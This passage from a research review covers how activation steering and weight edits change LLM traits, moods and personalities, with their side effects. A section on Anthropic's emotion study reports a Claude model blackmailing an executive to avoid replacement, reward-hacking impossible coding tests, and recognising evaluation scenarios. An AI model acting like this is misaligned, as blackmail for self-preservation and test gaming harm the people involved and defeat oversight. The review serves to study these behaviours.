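When Xu and Sheng looked for side effects of style edits, the largest drop in their exam results was on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Llama 3 8B fell from 59.05 to 55.64 and Qwen 2.5 7B from 60.17 to 56.81, about 3.4 points each. Xu and Sheng suggest, but don't test, that the edit makes the models slightly more willing to make confident but unverified statements. The drop could also come from a preference for colourful wording. Truthful answers to such questions are often plain or cautious, so a model that avoids plain answers could lose points without being any more confident.

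This drop of 3.4 points can be compared with the effect of an edit meant to make a model invent facts. Perin and colleagues measured how often a model ranked the truthful answer first on TruthfulQA. Adding hallucination lowered the figure from 37.6% to 35.0% on Llama 3.1 8B, and from 48.0% to 28.3% on Qwen 2.5 7B. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different versions of Llama and perhaps different scoring methods. The 3.4-point drop is small next to Qwen's loss of almost 20 points. But the test seems insensitive on Llama, where the edit raised the hallucination score from 17 to 99 and lowered the TruthfulQA figure by less than three points, so a small change on TruthfulQA is weak evidence that a model won't invent facts when it writes.

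Removing hallucination instead raised the figures to 39.2% and 52.8%. TruthfulQA doesn't use persona prompts, so this edit does more than make the model less likely to follow them.

Xu and Sheng also measured toxicity with the Perspective API, a service that rates text from 0 to 1 for qualities such as insult and profanity. After the style edits, the toxicity score rose from 0.11 to 0.16 on Llama 3 and from 0.10 to 0.20 on Llama 2 7B. The insult score rose from 0.07 to 0.11 on Llama 3 and from 0.07 to 0.09 on Llama 2 7B. Scores for severe toxicity, identity attacks and threats stayed at 0.03 or below.

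They blame styles with sharper vocabulary, such as pessimism, and write that the scores drop a good deal without those styles. They give no figures, and pessimism is not one of the eight styles in their main test, so it is unclear which styles these averages cover. The explanation is still plausible, because their pessimism prompt included a request for harsh words. A higher insult score in a gloomy model may therefore mean the edit worked.

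These edits made the models' language harsher but hardly changed how often they complied with harmful requests. Unsafe answers to direct requests rose from 2% to 4% on Llama 2 and from 5% to 7% on Llama 3, and the rates for jailbreak prompts changed by at most one percentage point.

Other traits may affect refusals more. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen 2.5 7B towards ten personality traits while it ran and gave it a standard set of harmful requests. The unsteered model complied with 25.3% of them. The rate rose to 29.8% with "inventive" and 29.1% with "careless", and fell to 21.1% with "nervous" and 20.5% with "consistent", which here means preferring routine and tradition. As one would expect, the model complied less when steered towards the cautious traits, but the changes are small and reported without margins of error. Emotion directions can also change a model's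 behavior, as the next section describes.

### What happens when two directions overlap

The cosine of the angle between two directions measures their overlap. It is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about ±1/64 (±0.016), so trait directions with a cosine of 0.3 overlap far more than random ones.

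Let r and s be two trait directions of length one with cosine c. The direction s has a part along r and a part p at right angles to it:

s = c r + p

The squared lengths of the two parts add up to 1, so the squared length of p is 1 − c². Removing r deletes the first part and leaves p, so the edit removes a fraction c² of the squared length of s.

If c = 0.5, for example, r could be (1, 0) and s could be (0.5, 0.866). Removing r from s leaves (0, 0.866), so s loses 25% of its squared length and 13% of its length. If c = 0.3, s loses only 9% of its squared length.

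The sign of the cosine c matters when an edit adds a trait, although it does not affect this fraction. Adding α units of r changes the reading along s by αc, so adding five units raises the reading by 2.5 if c = 0.5 and lowers it by 2.5 if c = −0.5.

On a particular text, a removal can lower the reading along s by a larger fraction than c². Removing r from an activation h lowers the reading along s by c(r·h), which depends on everything in the text that contributes to the reading along r. If c is 0.5 and h has a reading of 6 along r and 4 along s, the reading along s falls by 3, or 75%, whereas c² is 25%.

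Overlap is a poor explanation for asymmetry, because the cosine c between r and s is the same in both directions. An edit that pushes along its own direction changes the other trait's reading by its strength times c, so two side effects should differ only as much as the edits' strengths do. In the results of Perin and colleagues, the hallucination edit is about twice as strong as the evil edit. But on Llama it lowered evil by 69 points, while the evil edit lowered hallucination by 4. On Qwen the drops were 70 and 10. Trait scores level off near 0 and 100, so they don't follow the readings exactly, and overlap may still contribute. But overlap and strength could produce differences this large only if the scale were very uneven.

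### Do personality traits have separate directions?

Three studies of runtime steering measured the overlap between personality directions and reached seemingly contradictory conclusions. All three used the Big Five, a standard set of traits in psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety and low mood).

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, compared 5,000 texts high in each trait with 5,000 texts low in it. The directions for extraversion and openness had a cosine of 0.68, and those for agreeableness and neuroticism had a cosine of −0.55. By the c² rule, removing the extraversion direction would remove 47% of the squared length of the openness direction. Conscientiousness and extraversion hardly overlapped, with a cosine of 0.04. When the researchers made all five directions orthogonal,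 steering became much weaker, though they don't report by how much. They therefore separated only pairs with a cosine above 0.5, and suggest that coherent text depends on the shared parts.

They also found that three principal components (the main axes of variation in a set of vectors) accounted for 93% to 96% of the variation among the five directions in four models, which they take as evidence that personality occupies a small shared space. The figure is less striking than it looks, because principal component analysis normally subtracts the average first, and three components would then account for 75% of the variation even if the five directions had equal length and were at right angles to one another.

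Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim (2026), in *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, tested whether making trait directions orthogonal prevents side effects. They steered Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B up and down along each trait and compared a judge's ratings on a scale from 1 to 5, so the largest possible difference was 4. With the original directions on Llama, the target trait moved by 3.1 points on average, and the most affected other trait also moved by 3.1. With orthogonal directions, the averages were 3.1 and 2.9. On Ministral, the target moved by 2.4 points and the most affected other trait by 2.6 with the original directions, compared with 2.3 and 2.2 with orthogonal ones. Reporting only the largest of four side effects overstates the average side effect, but the comparison between original and orthogonal directions is fair.

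Setting the trait directions at right angles also seemed to make the text less fluent. On Llama, the fluency rating fell from 4.9 to 3.8 out of 5 for high extraversion, and from 3.8 to 2.8 for low openness. The higher rating in each pair comes from the 2025 study, so other differences between the two experiments may explain some of the fall.

The two studies share several researchers but seem to disagree about whether making the trait directions perpendicular weakens steering. The method used to make them perpendicular may explain this. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim preserved the original directions best with a symmetric method, which spreads the adjustment over all five directions. Each adjusted direction had a cosine of 0.83 to 0.94 with its original. A greedy method, which takes the traits in order and removes from each the part it shares with earlier ones, produced cosines between −1.00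 and 0.63. With the greedy directions, steering Llama towards conscientiousness made it less conscientious by 3 points. Removing shared parts can't reverse a direction, so the software probably flipped some of the signs. An unsuitable method could easily have weakened the steering in the 2025 study too.

Geometry explains some of the side effects that remained. The symmetric method makes the new directions orthogonal to each other, but not to the original ones. The original extraversion and openness directions have a cosine of 0.68, which is an angle of 47 degrees. The method widens this to 90 degrees by turning each direction 21.5 degrees, which leaves the new extraversion direction 68.5 degrees from the original openness direction. Their cosine is still 0.37, so steering extraversion still shifts openness.

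The greedy method doesn't have this problem. In any pair, the direction it adjusts later is exactly orthogonal to the original direction of the earlier trait. Yet on Llama, greedy steering for openness moved openness by 2.5 points and extraversion by 2.3, while greedy steering for extraversion moved extraversion by 3.1 and openness by 2.0. One of the two traits must have been adjusted later, so at least one of these large side effects occurred without any overlap between the directions. Because the directions are averages over several layers, some overlap may survive within a single layer. But the remaining effect more likely comes from how later layers process the edit, or from the ratings themselves. Changing the angles between directions can't separate traits that overlap in ordinary language. A lively reply, for example, sounds curious, sociable and friendly, so a judge may reasonably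 raise all three scores.

Feng and colleagues found a direction for each of the two poles of every Big Five trait. They describe the traits as "approximately orthogonal", but their appendix lists cosines of 0.75 between "calm" and "dependable", 0.64 between "outgoing" and "careless", and −0.71 between "calm" and "careless". They attribute these overlaps to stereotypes in the training text. By the c² rule, removing "calm" would remove more than half of the squared length of "dependable".

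Their evidence for independence comes more from behaviour. On Qwen 2.5 7B, steering towards "nervous" raised that trait's score by 83.8 points and the "careless" score by 15.4, although the two directions had a cosine of 0.60. In another test, they held the steering for "outgoing" fixed and varied it for "compassionate". Agreeableness rose from 85 to 98, while extraversion only rose from 84 to 86. But the fixed steering had already raised extraversion from its unsteered score of 45 to near its ceiling, which left less room for a side effect to appear.

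| Study | Models | Overlap between traits | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhandari, Fay and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and four others | Cosines from −0.55 to 0.68 | Forcing right angles weakened steering |
| Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim | Llama 3 8B, Ministral 8B | Cosines near 0 after adjustment | Largest side effect about as big as the intended effect |
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B | Cosines as large as 0.75 and −0.71 | Side effects under a fifth of the intended effect in the pairs tested |

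All the studies found pairs of traits whose directions overlap heavily, but they report different effects on behaviour, even for the same pair. When Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim steered agreeableness on Llama with directions at right angles, extraversion moved two-thirds as much as agreeableness did. Feng and colleagues found that it moved about one-ninth as much. Part of the gap comes from the range of the tests. The first study compared a very agreeable model with a very disagreeable one, and the disagreeable model may seem unpleasant in several ways at once. In the second, agreeableness never fell below 82 out of 100. The choice of models may explain the rest. Traits look independent when researchers steer gently and choose the pairs themselves, but this does not show that they are independent in general.

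### Predicting side effects

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, tested the geometric approach on a much larger scale. They steered two Gemma 3 models and Qwen 2.5 7B along 47 to 52 directions each, and a judge rated every answer for 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and rated behaviours showed a statistically significant side effect, or 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points, so disturbing the model in an arbitrary direction does not explain these effects. The personality edits in earlier sections were not compared with random directions.

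Many of the side effects were asymmetric. Among pairs in which each behaviour affected the other, 18% to 26% had effects of opposite sign. On the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine between two behaviours' directions cannot predict this asymmetry, because it is the same whichever behaviour is steered. Cosines explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refinements explained 23%. Two directions with a low cosine may therefore still interfere with each other.

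Ong and colleagues also found that the size of a side effect depended mostly on the behaviour affected and less on the behaviour being steered. This fits the results for weight edits, where every edit changed the evil trait, but almost none except the hallucination edit changed hallucination on Llama.

A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in all three models. It ranged from brevity to initiative and detailed explanation. This pattern could explain why MopeyMule is terse as well as gloomy, and why its reversed version is wordy as well as cheerful. Answer length alone accounted for no more than 19% of the side effects, so the pattern involves more than the number of words.

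*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors: One Agency Axis, Not Five Traits* (2026) found something similar in working habits. It covers five traits, including autonomy, persistence and deference to the user. All five directions mainly made the model more autonomous and less deferential. The persistence direction changed autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations and persistence by only 0.52. Each direction changed some other trait at least as much as its own, so the directions' names don't reliably describe their effects.

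Side effects may still be predictable by other means. Ong and colleagues used the unsteered model to estimate how steering would affect later layers. In the cases they flagged as major, they correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease 68% to 78% of the time. Someone planning a weight edit could try the same method first, but the researchers tested it only on runtime steering.

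### Combined edits

Perin and colleagues also removed all three traits at once by adding the three weight changes together. The table gives the highest of the three trait scores after this combined edit, then accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems.

| Method for removing all three traits | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98 / 77 | 80 / 79 |
| Runtime steering | 56 / 55 | 29 / 6 |
| Steer2Edit | 12 / 32 | 36 / 4 |
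| Training-free task vectors | 2 / 79 | 0.8 / 70 |
| Fine-tuned task vectors | 45 / 33 | 32 / 74 |

The training-free edits combined far better than the other methods, but they had a harmful side effect on each model. Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 78.5% to 69.6%, or 118 more wrong answers out of 1,319. The hallucination edit alone lowered accuracy to 72.6%, about two-thirds of the full drop. Removing evil and sycophancy together left accuracy at 78.9%, so combining edits isn't harmful in itself.

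Llama's mathematical performance didn't decline, but its writing became less coherent. Removing sycophancy alone left a sycophancy score of 15 and a coherence score of 90. Removing all three traits lowered sycophancy to 2 but coherence to 61, below the researchers' minimum of 70. Sycophancy may therefore have fallen partly because the text was too incoherent to express it. MMLU fell by about two points on Qwen and stayed level on Llama, so it was a poor indicator of either problem.

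Combinations of traits are harder to judge, because each trait has to remain visible. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, steered Qwen3 8B towards two traits at a time, covering all 171 pairs of 19 traits. Both traits stayed strong in 64 pairs, one dominated in 67, and in the other 40 each trait scored more than 20 points below what it reached alone. None of these 40 pairs included any of the three traits that the model already shows strongly by default, so they make up a third of the 120 pairs in which both traits had to come from steering.

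Some of these failures may come from steering too strongly. The researchers steered towards both traits at full strength. Adding two directions of length one gives a vector of length √(2 + 2c), where c is their cosine similarity. That length is 1.41 when the directions are at right angles and 1.73 when c is 0.5. Halving both strengths would show whether the traits are incompatible or the combined steering is just too strong.

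*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) describes another remedy, which is to train each new direction on activations that already include the earlier shifts. Without this step, the model reached several target traits at once much less often. The method is less simple than adding ready-made directions because each new direction depends on the earlier ones.

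Xu and Sheng combined pessimism with poetry in a weight edit. GPT-4 judged that 95% of the answers showed the mixed style, compared with 75% for a system prompt. The quality ratings were 7.36 for the edit and 7.55 for the prompt. This is the edit's clearest advantage over a prompt in their study. However, it is uncertain what the 75% refers to, because they print only one prompt result for two mixtures (the other is poetry with emoji) and write that such a baseline is "not readily applicable".

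The strength of the combined edit is also uncertain because Xu and Sheng don't report the weight of each direction in the sum. If both weights are 1 and the summed direction isn't rescaled, the edit becomes 2 + 2c times as strong, or three times as strong when c is 0.5. In that case, weights of about 0.58 would restore the original strength.

The choice of styles also makes the test easy to pass. The pessimistic and poetic directions already seemed to overlap when used separately, so a single shift toward literary writing might meet both criteria. Under the judge's lenient rule, a poetic answer with a hint of sadness would probably also pass. Separate scores for pessimism and poetry would show whether the edit combines them.

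## Runtime steering studies: emotions and personas in activations

Most evidence on mood comes from experiments that change a model's activations while it generates text and leave its weights alone. These experiments can show that a direction in the activations causes a mood, because adding it makes the text gloomier and subtracting it makes the text brighter. Researchers can then look for other behaviour that changes with it. But the change lasts only while they apply it, so these experiments don't test whether a permanent edit would survive a long conversation or further training. They also don't measure the harm a permanent edit might do, because researchers choose which texts, layers and sometimes individual words to steer, whereas a permanent edit affects everything the model reads and writes, including tax questions and program code.

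Steering results carry over best to an edit that stores the same vector as a bias, because the arithmetic is identical. For other edits, they indicate which behaviours may change but not by how much. In the matched comparison at one layer, for example, steering and the weight edit had different side effects.

### Emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". The model wrote 12 short stories for each emotion on each of 100 topics, about 205,000 in total. The researchers told it not to use the emotion's name or a direct synonym, so it had to convey fear, for example, through actions, dialogue and physical sensations.

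To find a direction for each emotion, the researchers averaged the activations over each story from the 50th token onwards, then over all the stories for that emotion, and subtracted the average for all emotions. They then found the main axes along which activations vary in emotionally neutral dialogues, enough to cover half the variance, and projected them out of the emotion directions. Most of their analyses use a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.

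A story about a sad character doesn't require the model to perform sadness, so these directions are less likely than MopeyMule's to contain role-play habits such as written-out sighs. They also respond to meaning. In one test, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, activation along the "terrified" direction rose in the later layers, although the user's wording stayed cheerful.

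Similar emotions have similar directions, with fear close to anxiety and sadness close to grief. The largest axis of variation accounts for 26% of the variance and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounts for 15% and roughly separates calm emotions from intense ones. For 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, positions on the first axis correlated with pleasantness at 0.81, and those on the second correlated with intensity at 0.66. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, and suspect that the emotion words alone might show a similar structure.

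The result partly supports the gloom-cheer axis that MopeyMule and Perky Pat seemed to share. Joy and sadness have a negative cosine in Claude, so they point in partly opposite directions. But the researchers subtracted the overall average, which made some negative cosines unavoidable, because vectors that add up to zero can't all point the same way. The two main axes leave 59% of the variance unexplained. Moving a model towards the unpleasant end of the first axis would not determine whether it became sad, frightened or angry.

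Claude's emotion directions track whichever emotion matters for the words at hand, rather than persisting as a person's sadness usually does after bad news. Sofroniew and colleagues also trained a classifier to detect a lasting emotional state that a character doesn't express. It did well on held-out dialogues of the same kind, but on ordinary documents it responded most strongly to passages with little emotional content. They suggest that a consistent tone may come from the model retrieving the relevant emotion again at each step. A permanent edit that adds a constant vector instead shifts the reading on every token, whatever the text is about.

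Anthropic's training seems to have produced a fairly uniform shift too. Just before responding, the finished model had higher readings for "brooding", "gloomy" and "sad" than the pretrained model, and lower readings for "playful" and "enthusiastic". The changes on neutral prompts correlated with those on emotionally challenging prompts at 0.90. The directions probably come from pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) follows trait directions through that phase in other models.

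### What emotion steering did to decisions

Sofroniew and colleagues first tested the model's preferences by asking it to choose between two activities at a time, covering all 4,032 ordered pairs from a set of 64. They converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, while helping to defraud elderly people scored 583. They then steered on the words describing half of the activities and left the other half alone. The "blissful" direction raised the steered activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual chess scale, if the model had been choosing an activity half the time, it would choose it about 77% of the time after the "blissful" shift and 15% after the "hostile" one.

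The next test cast the model as Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive responsible is having an affair. The researchers used an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version recognized such tests too often to attempt blackmail.

They also gave the model programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model could say so, or it could resort to reward hacking, which means satisfying the tests without doing the task. One task was to write a function that sums a list of numbers impossibly fast. The test lists happened to be regular sequences, so a function could pass by checking a few entries and applying a formula, but it would give wrong answers for other lists.

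The table shows how often the model blackmailed the executive and how often it cheated on the list task. A steering strength of 0.05 means the added vector is 5% as long as a typical activation at that layer.

| Steering at strength 0.05 | Blackmail | Cheating on the list task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
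| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |

Across seven programming tasks, the model cheated about 5% of the time when strongly steered away from desperation and about 70% of the time when strongly steered towards it. A general disturbance of the model could not easily explain these results, because steering in opposite directions along the same vector had opposite effects.

Whether an emotion is pleasant doesn't predict its effect on the model. Steering towards either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail. Anger increased it at low strengths, but at high strengths the model told the whole company about the affair, giving up its leverage. Reducing nervousness also increased blackmail, and the model expressed few of its usual moral reservations. A permanently fearless assistant might therefore sound confident but make worse decisions.

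The emotion often didn't show in the text. When the researchers steered towards desperation on the list task, the model cheated in calm, ordinary prose. When they steered away from calm, it also cheated, but its text used capitals and included a self-directed question about whether it was supposed to cheat. A judge rating only tone would have noticed only the second change.

Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, and steering away from them made it harsher. In one example, a user believes that their paintings predict the future. The unsteered model suggests coincidence and proposes testing the belief with a dated, sealed painting. With "loving" at strength 0.1, the model tells the user that their art "connects past, present and future in ways beyond understanding."

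### Consequences for a permanent mood edit

A mood edit may therefore change a model's decisions as well as its manner. An edit meant to make an assistant warmer could make it agree with false beliefs, and one meant to make it calmer could reduce cheating under pressure. MMLU and GSM8K would not detect either change. The size of these effects in an edited model is uncertain because Sofroniew and colleagues steered one large model in staged situations, while the weight edits in earlier sections changed other, mostly much smaller models.

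A permanent edit could also affect how the model understands other people. The same direction represents an emotion such as sadness whether it belongs to the user, Claude or a character in a story. An edit that removes the sadness direction would therefore remove it while the model reads a grieving user's message, which might make its reply less sympathetic. Comparing the edited model's replies to grieving and cheerful users would test this.

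Sofroniew and colleagues warn that training a model not to express negative emotions might leave the internal representations in place and teach the model to conceal them, a habit that could spread to other kinds of dishonesty. They also warn that suppressing the representations themselves might leave a model unable to recognize situations that call for concern. Both warnings are conjectures, because the study includes no training experiment of this kind.

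The second applies more directly to weight orthogonalization, which is the kind of change that could weaken the response to an overdose or an eviction notice. The edit targets the representation and never rewards the model for hiding anything, so there is no obvious reason for the model to learn concealment. Even so, an edit that only makes gloomy wording rarer might leave related directions active, so a cheerful trait score would not be proof that the underlying emotion representations were gone.

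### Persona Vectors and the work that followed

Much of the work on trait edits builds on *Persona Vectors*, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues published in July 2025. As Lambert describes it, their method requires only the name of a trait and a short description, such as "excessive agreeableness and flattery" for sycophancy. A strong language model turns the description into pairs of system prompts, one that elicits the trait and one that suppresses it. The researchers average the activations for each type of prompt and take the difference, which gives a direction for each layer. They then choose the layer where steering has the strongest effect. Perin and colleagues later used this kind of contrast, and the benchmark from *Persona Vectors*, for their weight edits.

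The effect grows with steering strength. Lambert describes a model steered towards evil that gives slightly less ethical advice at a strength of 0.5, suggests manipulation and deception at 1.5, and produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm at 2.5. These numbers multiply a direction at its original length, so they aren't comparable with the strengths in the Claude study. Some later research suggests an inverted U, where steering harder eventually weakens the trait. Steering also reduces the model's ability somewhat, and in the earlier comparison with weight edits this was clearer on GSM8K than on MMLU.

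Chen and colleagues also used the directions to study changes in the weights during fine-tuning. Training can shift a model's average reading along a trait direction even when nobody intends to change its personality. Before training begins, researchers can identify the examples likely to cause this shift by comparing the activations for each example with those for the original model's own answer to the same prompt. The reading at the end of a user's prompt can also predict how strongly the model will show the trait in its answer.

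The same directions can prevent the shift. In preventative steering, researchers add the unwanted direction while they fine-tune the model. If the reading starts at 2 and the training data would raise it to 5, steering can supply the three units instead, leaving less pressure to change the weights. When the researchers stop steering, the reading should return to about 2. A vector used only during training can therefore affect what the model permanently learns.

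Feng and colleagues later combined these vectors into personality profiles. They found that a trait's score rose almost linearly with steering strength for nine of their ten directions. "Dependable" had little room to rise because the model already scored highly on it, while "self-interested" changed little even under strong steering. They attribute both results to the model's earlier training.

Zeng and colleagues tested this pattern on 53 traits in Qwen3 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. They call a trait natural if it scores at least 70 out of 100 without steering and gains no more than 10 points with it. A trait is steerable if it starts below 70 and gains at least 10. Qwen had 24 natural traits and 28 steerable ones, while gpt-oss-20b had 29 and 18. All nine traits related to completing tasks, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. A psychologist who had not seen the results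 judged which of 17 traits were desirable in a clinician, and the judgments matched the models' defaults for 16 of them.

Zeng and colleagues conclude that steering changes a model's default traits less than traits that depart from those defaults. But a trait that already scores 95 can rise by only five points, and they steered only towards each trait. Their results show that default traits are hard to strengthen, but not that they are hard to remove, as they would have to be if they were a deep part of the model's character.

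Lambert also describes a method from *The Assistant Axis* (2026) that steers a model only when its activations fall too far from its usual assistant character. The method measures how far activations lie towards that character and raises any reading below a set minimum to that minimum. If the minimum is 4, a reading of 6 stays at 6 and a reading of 1 rises to 4. This leaves most ordinary text unaffected, which adding a constant vector can't do. But the rule isn't affine, because it treats readings above and below the minimum differently, so an edit to a matrix and its bias can't reproduce it exactly.

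Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026), in *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models with Internal Activations*, used persona vectors to measure personality instead of controlling it, because questionnaire scores can change when someone rewords a question. Their method finds where the model's neutral activations lie between those for prompts that discourage a trait and those for prompts that encourage it. If the neutral activations are a quarter of the way from the discouraging end to the encouraging end, and a judge gives answers to the discouraging prompts an average score of 10 and answers to the encouraging prompts 90, the neutral score is 10 + 0.25 × 80 = 30.

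This method could miss a mood edit that adds the same vector everywhere, because the edit would move all three sets of activations equally and leave the neutral set a quarter of the way between the other two. The score would change only if the judge rated the prompted answers differently. Measurements inside a model can be more stable than questionnaires, but they don't replace reading what the edited model writes.

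A direction that measures a trait well may steer it poorly. According to *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026), Frising and Balcells found that directions for the Big Five traits detected personality effectively but were weaker at steering it. *VSPO* (2026) cites further evidence that steering depends heavily on how researchers build the vector, which layer they choose and how strongly they apply it.

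### Steering compared with prompts and training

*Psychological Steering in LLMs* (Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues, October 2025) compared several ways to give four models an emotion or a personality. In the emotion tasks, which came from psychology, the models reported how they felt, completed ambiguous stories, recalled words and described invented memories.

The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. The second column shows how often GPT-4o recognized the intended emotion in open-ended answers. The third shows how often the model picked that emotion from a list when asked about its own state, which doesn't measure whether it feels the emotion. Fluency and coherence scores range from 1 to 5.

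| Method | Emotion in open answers | Emotion in self-report | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | – | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Strong instruction | 77.5% | 100% | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Strong instruction with examples | 87.3% | 100% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Steering, two middle layers | 74.5% | 98.6% | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Steering, all layers | 69.9% | 74.8% | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Steering, all layers, best for open answers | 92.4% | 33.8% | 2.4 | 1.7 |
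| Fine-tuning on examples | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Preference training | 57.8% | 34.0% | 4.5 | 3.8 |

The first two steering rows use the same data and method for finding the direction. Steering only two middle layers kept the text readable and conveyed the emotion slightly more often than steering every layer, which made the text unreadable. The weight edits of Perin and colleagues also worked best in the middle layers.

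Prompts with examples produced the best combination of emotion and text quality, but asking for slight or intense emotion changed the result only a little. Adjusting the strength of a steering vector gave finer control over intensity, though too much strength quickly damaged the text. A permanent edit loses much of this control because it applies the same strength in every conversation.

The last steering row also shows that one measure can be a poor substitute for another. The emotion appeared in 92% of open answers, but the model named it in only 34% of its self-reports. Similarly, models trained to be more or less extraverted did well on a multiple-choice questionnaire but showed the trait less clearly when they described what they would do in particular situations.

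Banayeeanzade and colleagues then looked for side effects. Steering toward joy made Llama 3.1 8B less likely to correct false information in a question, more biased on several measures and more willing to comply with harmful requests. Steering toward anger made its language more toxic but somewhat improved its protection of private information, perhaps because its answers were shorter and it refused more often. A joyful prompt also weakened refusals, so this effect probably comes from the mood rather than from steering, which makes it more likely that a cheerful weight edit would have the same effect. Xu and Sheng found little change in unsafe answers after their style edits, but they didn't report results for happiness separately.

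### Choices in games

Games let researchers measure a model's decision separately from the words around it. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built directions for altruism and forgiveness in Qwen 2.5 7B. For each trait, the model answered 50 dilemmas with five prompts that encouraged the trait and five that discouraged it. They then steered the model at layer 20 while it played economic games and explained its choices.

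In the Dictator Game, one player receives $100 and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. The unsteered model gave $15 on average. With steering towards altruism at a strength of 3, it gave as much as $55. In its explanations, the word "kind" went from almost never appearing to appearing about once per response, and "utility" nearly disappeared.

Steering away from altruism worked less well. It made the model slightly more selfish at first, but beyond a strength of −2 its offers in two games rose again. Sun and Zhang suggest that selfishness may not be the opposite end of the altruism direction. The model's text also became less coherent at extreme strengths, sometimes switching between English and Chinese, and this breakdown may explain part of the reversal.

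Steering towards forgiveness raised the judge's ratings of the model's language in every game, but in several games the model's choices became less forgiving. In one version of the Trust Game, the model decides how much money to send to a player who betrayed it before. The strongly steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence step by step, which the judge rated as highly forgiving, but it sent a cautious sum of around $30. Without steering, the model more often sympathized with the other player's difficulties and pointed out what both could gain.

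How researchers build a direction helps explain the gap. They select answers that a judge rates as forgiving and average the activations over every token. Most of those tokens belong to explanations, and only a few state a decision. The direction can therefore capture how people talk about forgiveness, including caution and gradual trust, without capturing a willingness to take the risk. Adding the direction makes such talk more likely, which may then lead to a smaller payment.

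Desperation in Claude showed the opposite pattern, changing its decisions a lot but its wording little. A trait score based on text can therefore overstate a change in behaviour or miss it. To test a permanent edit towards forgiveness, researchers would need to check both how kindly the model writes about a betrayal and what it does after one.

Sun and Zhang also built separate directions for expectations about other players, which changed the model's predictions about others more than the directions for its own altruism and forgiveness did. An edit that makes a model generous may therefore leave its predictions about others fairly distrustful.

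The evidence that emotions change decisions is weaker for small models. In *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) steered 23 models towards six emotions in games drawn from *Diplomacy*, *StarCraft II* and invented workplace situations. They measured how far each decision moved, as a fraction of the possible range, and whether it moved in the direction expected for people, based on psychology. For example, if a model can give away between 0 and 10 coins and joy raises its gift from 4 to 7, the decision has moved by 0.3. If people also give more when happy, the movement in the expected direction is +0.3.

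Emotion steering moved Llama 3.2 1B by an average of 0.393, but random vectors moved it by 0.401. When the models wrote out their reasoning, random vectors moved decisions slightly further than emotion vectors did in all 23 models. Most of the movement is therefore weak evidence of an effect specific to emotion. On the second measure, emotion vectors averaged up to 0.07 in the expected direction, while random vectors never exceeded 0.01, so the emotion vectors carried a little information about how emotions affect people, but almost none in the Gemma models.

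The steering may not have induced the intended emotions reliably. In a separate check on Qwen 2.5 models, Lin and colleagues steered one layer at a time and asked the model to name its emotion. Even at the highest strength, fear became the leading answer in only 4 of 88 layers, and anger in 29. The main experiment steered a third of the layers at once, so its effect may have been stronger. Still, weak steering could explain why the emotion vectors behaved so much like random ones.

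In 18 of the 23 models, decisions shifted more when the model reasoned in writing before answering. Lin and colleagues suggest that an early bias can build up as the model writes, and in Qwen3 longer reasoning came with more emotional words and larger shifts. Permanent edits also act on every token of the reasoning, so a small push on each token could lead to a different decision, even if the final answer shows no trace of the mood.

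## Stress tests: long conversations, opposing instructions and further training

A trait edit can persist in three senses: the changed weights stay in the model file, the trait shows throughout a conversation, and the trait survives pressure such as a contrary prompt or further training. The first is guaranteed until someone changes the file. The other two depend on how the rest of the model responds to the edit, so they have to be measured.

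### Forty turns with an edited model

Xu and Sheng tested Llama 3 8B in conversations of up to 40 turns. They mixed small talk, which brings out tone, with longer questions, which fill the context window. They capped the window at 8,192 tokens and deleted the oldest text whenever a conversation exceeded that length. GPT-4 judged whether each response still showed the target style, such as pessimism.

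A system prompt kept the style strong until about turn 36, when the software deleted the prompt along with other old text and adherence dropped to 0%. Repeating the prompt at every turn kept the style but filled the context window by turn 23. The edited model's adherence stayed above 98%, and Xu and Sheng write that it keeps its style "indefinitely".

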